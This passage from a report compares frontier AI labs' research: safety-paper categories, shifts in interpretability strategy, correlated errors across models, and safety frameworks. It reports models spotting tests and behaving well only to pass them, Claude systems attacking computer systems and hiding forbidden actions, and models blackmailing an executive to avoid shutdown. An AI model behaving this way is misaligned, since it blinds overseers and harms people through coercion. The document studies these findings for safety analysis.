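Some of the scientific models differ greatly from language models but are not alternatives to them. AlphaGenome learned from laboratory measurements of how DNA behaves. It would still work if the approach behind chatbots turned out to be mistaken, but nobody could use it to write software. A Rao–Stirling index that placed such models far from language models would therefore overstate how many alternatives the labs have to their main method.

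A distinct research programme can lose ground inside one company, as happened in mathematics at Google DeepMind. In 2024 the company attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad problems with AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in the formal language Lean, and a companion system for geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. In 2025 it used a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language throughout. OpenAI's system did too, and both scored 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind's approach to this contest had moved much closer to OpenAI's, although it didn't abandon AlphaProof.

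Continual learning could replace the practice of training a model and then freezing it, but a network that learns new facts tends to overwrite old ones. Researchers at Meta and Berkeley gave a model a large store of memory slots and updated only the few slots most specific to the new material. Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts lowered the model's score on an older set of questions by 89%, while updating only those slots lowered it by 11% for the same amount of new learning.

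Automated AI research could make the labs' work more alike or more varied, depending on what they ask it to optimise. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google DeepMind used it to speed up one component of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Work like that makes the existing method more efficient and so harder to displace. But the same tools could also run fair tests of alternatives, which human teams rarely have time for.

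Google and Meta made the clearest attempts in the table to replace some part of the standard method, and both can fund research from advertising revenue. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's expectation that organisations with their own resources have more room to differ. But the sample is small and selective, and a rich parent company doesn't guarantee that a programme will last. Yann LeCun, who had championed V-JEPA's approach at Meta, left in late 2025 to pursue it at a new company.

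### What the labs' safety papers cover

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the best-known count of the labs' safety research. It covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, read titles and abstracts, and put each paper in the one category that fit best.

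| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network computes its answers) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal guarantees | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms (deliberately misaligned models for study) | 1 |
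| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

The two largest of the eleven categories hold 50 of the 80 papers. Two papers drawn at random would belong to the same category about 24% of the time, roughly as often as if the labs had spread their papers evenly over four categories.

Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of the three companies' interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's history and values explained this more than commercial incentives did. If the three companies had merged in 2022, interpretability research might have depended on whether Anthropic's people ran the safety department.

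Published papers may not show all of the labs' research, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Research on human feedback helps with all three, since it makes chatbots more polite and more helpful. They expected companies to have little new incentive to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design.

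That forecast looks too pessimistic for model organisms. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) tests an Anthropic auditing method on an intentionally misaligned model. In 2025, OpenAI trained models on bad advice in narrow fields and studied how the bad behaviour spread to other fields. A company needs a model with a known fault to test whether its auditing tools work, and the IAPS analysis seems to have underrated this commercial reason for building one.

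A later count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), runs to March 2025 and uses eight different categories, so its figures don't extend the IAPS series. After adjusting for authorship, it attributes 255 papers on safety and reliability to companies (about 20% of their generative AI papers) and 438 to universities (about 14% of theirs). The companies' work is again concentrated, this time in alignment and in testing and evaluation. They published little on what happens after release, and work on the safety of agents was notably absent, although agents were already a commercial priority. The companies may have done more of this work in private, but outside researchers couldn't build on it.

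### Shared programmes and shared assessors

The three American labs all work on oversight by AI, in which models help people judge outputs that are too long or too difficult to check unaided. Anthropic has models grade answers against its constitution. OpenAI has tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than they are. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan gives an important role to debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments before a judge. One of these techniques could fail without the others failing, but all three assume that a model can notice another model's mistakes, which is less likely if both tend to make the same ones.

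All the labs also test for deception. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that specialises in such tests, reported that they had trained the o3 model to reason about rules against covert behaviour. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but part of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic ran into the same problem that month.

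Model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection, is probably the least shared of these programmes. Anthropic announced a research programme on it in April 2025 and in August let some Claude models end abusive conversations.

Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, each using its own safety tests, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini about as well aligned as its own or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. If the companies merged, they could keep two testing teams, but it would be harder to preserve each team's commercial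 interest in finding the other's faults.

Outside assessors may replace some of that rivalry. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended).

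OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise on evaluator access but may not have fulfilled it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded in September by promising the same. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements and the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't provide that level of access. If several labs hire the same few assessors, they will also share whatever those assessors overlook.

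### Two labs change course on interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an input. Early on, they found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts wherever those concepts don't interfere. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can interpret the activations.

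The sparse autoencoder was the main tool for untangling. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from them. In its basic form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises having many active features. With luck, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as deception or unsafe code.

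Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on this method. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year they had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer a network. They had been judging their autoencoders by the two terms in the formula, and had come to doubt that this was informative. A lower error is better, but nobody could say how low it had to be for the features to be useful. They learned more by trying the features on practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a detector built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. Results on removing unwanted knowledge from a model were also poor.

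Nanda and colleagues concluded that a project should start from a problem that matters for safety and measure its progress on a "proxy task", a test on which success would change their minds. They didn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time.

Anthropic announced its new priorities a year later, on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Demand for interpretability work had also grown, because Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators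 needed to know what the models had been "thinking". Another of Lindsey's reasons is that several labs rely on reading their models' written reasoning, so losing it would affect them all.

Anthropic was doing pragmatic interpretability before Google DeepMind published its post advocating the approach, even though Anthropic announced its own strategy a year later. The post's leading example was work by Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Nanda opened the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with the same case.

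The two groups had also been talking for years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out the field's unsolved problems that January, and its co-authors included Lindsey and others from Anthropic and Nanda and others from Google DeepMind. Bilal Chughtai, who was at Apollo Research when the paper came out, had co-written Google DeepMind's post by December.

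A common obstacle explains the change better than imitation does. Each lab had its own evidence, since one had disappointing experiments and the other had a run of incidents. The same need arose at OpenAI, which had no part in either announcement. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that after OpenAI's AI caused security breaches in the summer of 2026, the company's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that Anthropic had backed. Still, the first two labs also shared some evidence, so their judgements against full reverse-engineering weren't independent.

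The new approach has already produced different tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. This method keeps the autoencoder's basic design but replaces the list of features with ordinary text. The training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, yet they became more informative as it went on. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions exposed cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't mention it. Anthropic released the code and versions for popular open models, so competitors can adopt the method.

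Some readers of Google DeepMind's post thought the field would lose something from the change. One argued that nobody could have named the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance, and that asking for results within ten years drives out the curiosity behind real breakthroughs. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. A third, a long-standing sceptic, blamed the field's earlier enthusiasm on hero worship of Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did most to establish it. If the sceptic is right, the labs had herded into the ambitious programme before they left it together.

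There is now some evidence that the labs also shared a mistaken assumption. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that much of the field, Cammarata included, misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model that early researchers studied most, were easy to interpret. Cammarata traces this to faults in the network's design and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata believes the same is true of most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

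If superposition tangles networks much less than the labs thought, several of them spent years building tools to untangle networks that didn't need much untangling. That would be close to the textbook harm of a monoculture. Google DeepMind's practical tests showed that the autoencoders performed disappointingly, but not why. The results would be just as expected if superposition were real and autoencoders were a poor tool for dealing with it.

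Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the practical case for studying neurons directly is still mixed. Shone and Dunlap tested individual neurons in open-weight language models as safety tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adjusting the neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Shone did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Dunlap is also at Anthropic. They published it ten days before Lindsey's update, so Anthropic was supporting a new attempt to interpret networks neuron by neuron while its main team was giving up on explaining them in full.

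## Whether models from different labs make the same mistakes

Labs can keep their training methods secret, but anyone with access to their models can ask the models the same questions and compare the answers. The wrong answers are the most informative, just as they are for a teacher who suspects cheating. Errors are correlated when different models share mistakes more often than they would if each model erred independently. Correlated errors would undermine the labs' plans to have one model check another's work.

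### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
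|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what predicts agreement. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. More accurate models therefore shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Hugging Face, company and base architecture mattered more. Sharing a company added about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8.

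On the Helm leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions. They gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of those cases, which is all but about four of 3,100. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Separately trained models would hardly ever match this closely, so most likely one model derives from the other or the leaderboard's records contain an error.

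Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity called CAPA, which allows for the models' accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, and c_exp is what it would be for two independent models with the same accuracies. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and each question has m options,

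c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers agreement on a wrong one. For two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical, fully confident ones. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie.

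Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. κ rose with accuracy, and more strongly in instruction-tuned models. Models built on Mamba, a state-space architecture, didn't clearly add diversity.

In a test of oversight, nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. In training, a strong model learned more from a weaker supervisor if the two made different mistakes.

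Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested later models, including GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now more than a year old. It used 1,125 questions from research tasks in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. In chemistry and physics, these four models tended to do well and badly on the same tasks, with correlations above 0.8 for every pair. On four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, all four made the same mistake. Song and colleagues therefore expect little benefit from having models from several companies vote on the hardest questions.

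### How much agreement to expect by chance

Each of these results depends on a null model, an assumption about how often independent models would agree. If the null model is too simple, ordinary features of a test will look like monoculture.

Mistakes in the answer key are one such feature, and Song and colleagues note that widely used science tests contain some. Suppose that 5% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong and that two models make independent errors. If both have a true accuracy of 60%, they will give the same answer on 37% of the questions marked wrong for both. If both have a true accuracy of 90%, this rises to 78%, because on most of the questions marked wrong for both, both models chose the correct answer and the key is wrong. Wrong keys could explain some of the increase in agreement among better models.

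Differences in difficulty have a larger effect. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data with item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. The probability that model j gets question i right is

P = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is higher for easier questions, and a_i is how much ability matters on that question. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability.

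Suppose two models with θ = 0.5 take a test on which a is always 1. Each has a 93% chance of answering correctly on the easy half of the questions, where d is 1, and a 31% chance on the hard half, where d is −1, for an overall accuracy of 62%. A null model based only on overall accuracy predicts that they will be both right or both wrong on 53% of the questions. They will in fact do so on 72%, even though neither influences the other and they share no flaw. A null model that also includes difficulty predicts the full 72%.

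This also applies to Kim's measure, which looks only at questions that both models got wrong. If one wrong option attracts 80% of all mistakes and two others attract 10% each, independent models will choose the same wrong answer 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more than the 60% on Helm. Jo and colleagues accounted for this by treating every answer option as a separate item with its own difficulty.

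They subtracted the null model's predicted probability from each actual result (1 or 0) and calculated how strongly these differences correlated between AI models. The correlations were high on both leaderboards when the null model left out difficulty. Adding difficulty shrank them substantially and changed some from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Goel and colleagues had considered difficulty as an explanation and dismissed it because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But that check doesn't give each question its own expected level of agreement. In the example above, difficulty produces all of the excess agreement, whether or not the harder half of the questions shows more of it.

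The new result still doesn't show that the models are independent, because the null model estimates each question's difficulty from the answers of the same models it is used to test. Suppose ten models from one lab all fail a question because of a flaw in their training. If the data include only those ten, the question will be rated as hard and their shared failure will look normal. Adding ten models from elsewhere that get the question right would lower its estimated difficulty and make the first lab's shared failure visible.

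Jo and colleagues found this effect in practice. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the models appeared uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and data. Correlations appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They saw the same thing with 40 random forests, a simple kind of prediction program, that guessed whether people earned more than $50,000. The forests' similarity became visible only when other kinds of program were added. Analysing only similar models can therefore make them look independent. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of agreement without monoculture.

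They left open whether a monoculture exists among the models on Helm. They concluded that some monoculture exists on Hugging Face, whose models come from a wider range of contributors, because the models there formed two clusters that matched their developers more closely than the subjects they were good at.

The right null model depends on the purpose. Someone who uses one model to check another needs to know how often both fail, whether the cause is a hard question or the same bad training source. The cause matters in the merger debate, because an unusual lab could be valuable if only models trained in the usual way get a question wrong, while a merger loses nothing on questions that no possible method could answer. Human answers would help to separate these cases, since a wrong option that every model picks but few people do probably reflects how the models were made.

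The null model also matters for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models that are now several generations old (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and Gemini's correlations with the other two were 0.75 and 0.74. Earlier research had typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, and from this comparison Spiro concluded that the three models amount to one forecaster with some noise.

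The high correlations are less surprising than they look, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and both models in a pair are measured against the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If two forecasters pick numbers at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, their forecasts have a variance of 0.04. Their errors will then have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than for any pair in the study. Comparing forecasts separately for questions that resolved as yes and questions that resolved as no would remove this effect. Spiro's better evidence for a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

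### Open-ended answers

Many requests have no right answer, so researchers compare the content of the responses instead. They usually convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a line of iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river, and a smaller group of responses called it a weaver.

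In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that responses to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, since any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary. In Jiang's data, they measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, which they treat as the original study's threshold for convergence.

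An effect remains, because 61% of the response pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported for one sampling method had a similarity above 0.8. But both responses in each pair came from the same model, so this is evidence that models repeat themselves. Between different models, the lowest average similarity is almost exactly the level found for responses with different ideas, which supports a weaker hivemind effect across labs than the original comparison suggested.

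Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in 13.6%. In the part of Jiang's data they could check, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. The description of two main groups was therefore inaccurate, but mostly because the river was so dominant. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* more cautiously describes two regions in a two-dimensional plot and says that the unrelated responses aren't a matched baseline.

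People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with paid volunteers, but suspected that most of the answers came from language models. Asking models for the work of a poet who avoids clichés made their responses more varied, and the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified. The number of different ideas didn't clearly increase.

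Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether models from different labs are becoming more similar. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and measured the distance (1 minus similarity) between models from different providers. On a psychological test that involves listing unusual uses for a common object, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang's requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The trend was downward in all 1,000 repeated analyses with different selections of models.

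In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 recent models on 25 measures of content and style. They found that the models' outputs had similar content but different wording. They then followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026.

| Measure | Change in distance between models |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | −10.0% |
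| Sentence-by-sentence match in meaning | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

On 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, the models became less similar to each other. Over the same period, each model's own responses became more repetitive on most measures.

Both studies found that models are growing more alike when measured by the embedding of the whole response, the only measure they share. Their conflict comes from differences that this measure misses. Two answers about how to save money could both cover budgeting, debt and investment, and so have similar embeddings, even if one recommends paying off a mortgage early and the other recommends buying shares instead. Sentence matching would detect that difference. Qiu and colleagues checked the measures against people's ratings of 90 pairs of responses, and sentence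 matching correlated better with perceived similarity of meaning (0.61) than whole-response embeddings did (0.42).

Sentence matching is therefore the better guide to whether models share specific ideas, and its results are evidence against growing uniformity. The changes in style matter much less, because a distinctive closing phrase wouldn't protect anyone from bad advice that every model gives. But the trend comes from five families of fairly small open models, including Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite, which are not the labs' best. Patel and colleagues included leading closed models but took only one response per request and used the coarser measure. Neither study used sentence matching to track the frontier labs' main models over time.

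### Harmful behaviour

The mistakes that matter most for safety are harmful actions. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model that manages email at a fictional company learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic counted how often each model used the affair to blackmail the executive.

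| Developer | Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Some models behaved very differently. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original scenario, and in a version that Anthropic adapted for them, they resorted to blackmail 9% and 1% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed nobody at first, but did so 12% of the time after Anthropic added an instruction to think about its goal.

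Five developers had all released models that would blackmail someone under enough pressure. But Anthropic deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so their shared failure is weaker evidence that they are alike. Blackmail rates ranged from 1% to 80% among OpenAI's models alone, which made a model's developer a poor guide to how it would behave, though the changes to the scenario may account for part of that gap.

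Similar rates of misbehavior in one scenario also don't show that models misbehave in the same scenarios. Showing that would require testing them on many varied scenarios. Two models that misbehave in different scenarios could usefully monitor each other, but if they misbehave in the same ones, the monitor would be most likely to fail when it was needed.

These models are also old, and developers have known about the blackmail test since 2025. A newer model that passes may have better values, or it may have recognised the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with Anthropic's usual safety tests.

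### What shared outputs reveal about shared methods

Different methods can lead to the same answers. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a possible reason, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that models' internal representations of their inputs (their activations) grow more alike as the models improve, even when one model learned from text and another from images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. Text and images are both "shadows" of the same world, so good models of either should represent that world in similar ways.

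Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which Huh gave captioned pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the captions to 11 language models, then checked whether both kinds of model grouped the same items together. The match improved steadily as the models became more powerful. Alexei Efros, who had advised three of the paper's four authors, objected that Wikipedia captions are meant to contain much the same information as their pictures, whereas most pictures contain much that words can't convey.

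This research also had a problem with null models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike merely because they are larger. Some measures give a higher score by chance when each layer has more neurons. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, which is likely to be higher by chance when there are more pairs to compare. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

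Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and used the resulting scores as a baseline. Against that baseline, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations disappeared. Models still placed the same items closest to each other, but at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

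Even in its weaker form, the hypothesis gives a reason to expect rival labs' models to agree without any copying. It explains shared correct answers better than shared mistakes, though, because a model that represented the world perfectly would make no mistakes. Shared mistakes need a common source of distortion, and the training data are an obvious candidate. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found that scientific models trained on different datasets represent small molecules in very similar ways. But when the structures were very different from those in training, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information, so they were alike because of what they hadn't learned.

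Models may also pick up mistakes from human writing. Spiro found that the three forecasting models were biased on much the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87, though across only five categories. Song and colleagues also suspect that the shared errors in science come more from similar training data and objectives than from architecture, and Goel's result for Mamba fits this.

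Post-training also contributes to the similarity between models. Qiu and colleagues compared two series of models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. The distance in meaning between their outputs fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Both series come from the Allen Institute for AI, so the figures may not apply to labs whose training methods are less similar.

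Differences between models are easier to interpret than similarities. If two models fail on different questions, something in their training must have differed, although it may only have been the random starting weights. A similarity could come from shared data, a shared training method, distillation, a common supplier or the fact that both models learn about the same world. Near-identical errors, like those of text-unicorn and Palmyra, are the exception because they point to a common origin.

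An experiment could separate some of these causes by training different architectures on the same text and one architecture on different texts, then checking which group of models shares more mistakes. If the text matters most, a unified project could gain more variety from one team with unusual data than from several teams with unusual architectures.

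## How similar the safety frameworks are

If models from several labs can fail in the same way, it matters whether the labs would all look for that failure in the same way. The labs describe their plans in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

### From a danger to a decision

A framework starts from a named danger, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The lab then sets a capability threshold for that danger. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model crossed the biological weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The lab tests whether a model has crossed the threshold, for example by asking it questions written by virologists or comparing how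 well beginners plan the work with and without its help. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards, typically filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security to stop anyone stealing the weights. Somebody at the lab then decides whether to go on training the model, use it internally or release it.

Every step needs judgement. Suppose beginners get 20% of the steps right by themselves and 45% with the model. No one can tell from the word "significantly" whether a 25-point improvement is enough.

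Older risk management standards require more than this, and researchers at Oxford compared the frameworks with such standards in October 2025. Under ISO 31000, the best known, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, then estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. A capability threshold covers only what a model can do, so a lab could know exactly how much its model helps a beginner and still have no estimate of how many beginners will try to cause harm.

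METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025. The comparison lists nine shared elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a testing schedule, oversight, and a procedure for updates.

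A search for common elements will find some, and METR also warns that some of the policies differ substantially. Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophes. xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. In August 2025 xAI said it would accept a model for release if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. That is a numerical limit on how a model tends to behave, whereas Anthropic's weapons threshold describes in words what a model can do.

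### Imitation

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version in December, and Google DeepMind (2024) published its own in May 2024. No law required the three labs to publish these frameworks.

The early frameworks were more alike in their basic idea than in their design. Anthropic ranked models by "AI Safety Levels", based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI scored its models from low to critical in four categories, one of which was persuasion. Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Labs seem to have copied a competitor's idea and then developed their own versions, much as they did with reasoning models after o1. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that the wider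 discussion of such frameworks informed it, and sets out the core components they share.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way that safety practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party and gives no example that an outsider could check, but the mechanism is plausible. It depends on rivalry, since a unified project would have nobody to lose recruits to.

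Some of the similarity may have come from METR instead. METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general case for such policies in the same month that Anthropic published its first one. It has since tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Companies that consult the same experts could end up with similar policies without reading each other's.

### Outside pressure

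Governments became involved early. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, so even OpenAI's first framework appeared under some outside pressure. Firmer requirements came later:

- **The Seoul commitments.** In May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep it below them. The promises were voluntary.
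- **The EU code of practice**, from July 2025, offers companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter and have the most capable models must keep a framework, assess four named dangers, bring in outside evaluators in most cases and report serious incidents. The four dangers are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
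- **California's SB 53**, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework and follow it. They must explain any material change within 30 days and report critical safety incidents within 15. A violation can cost up to $1 million.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.
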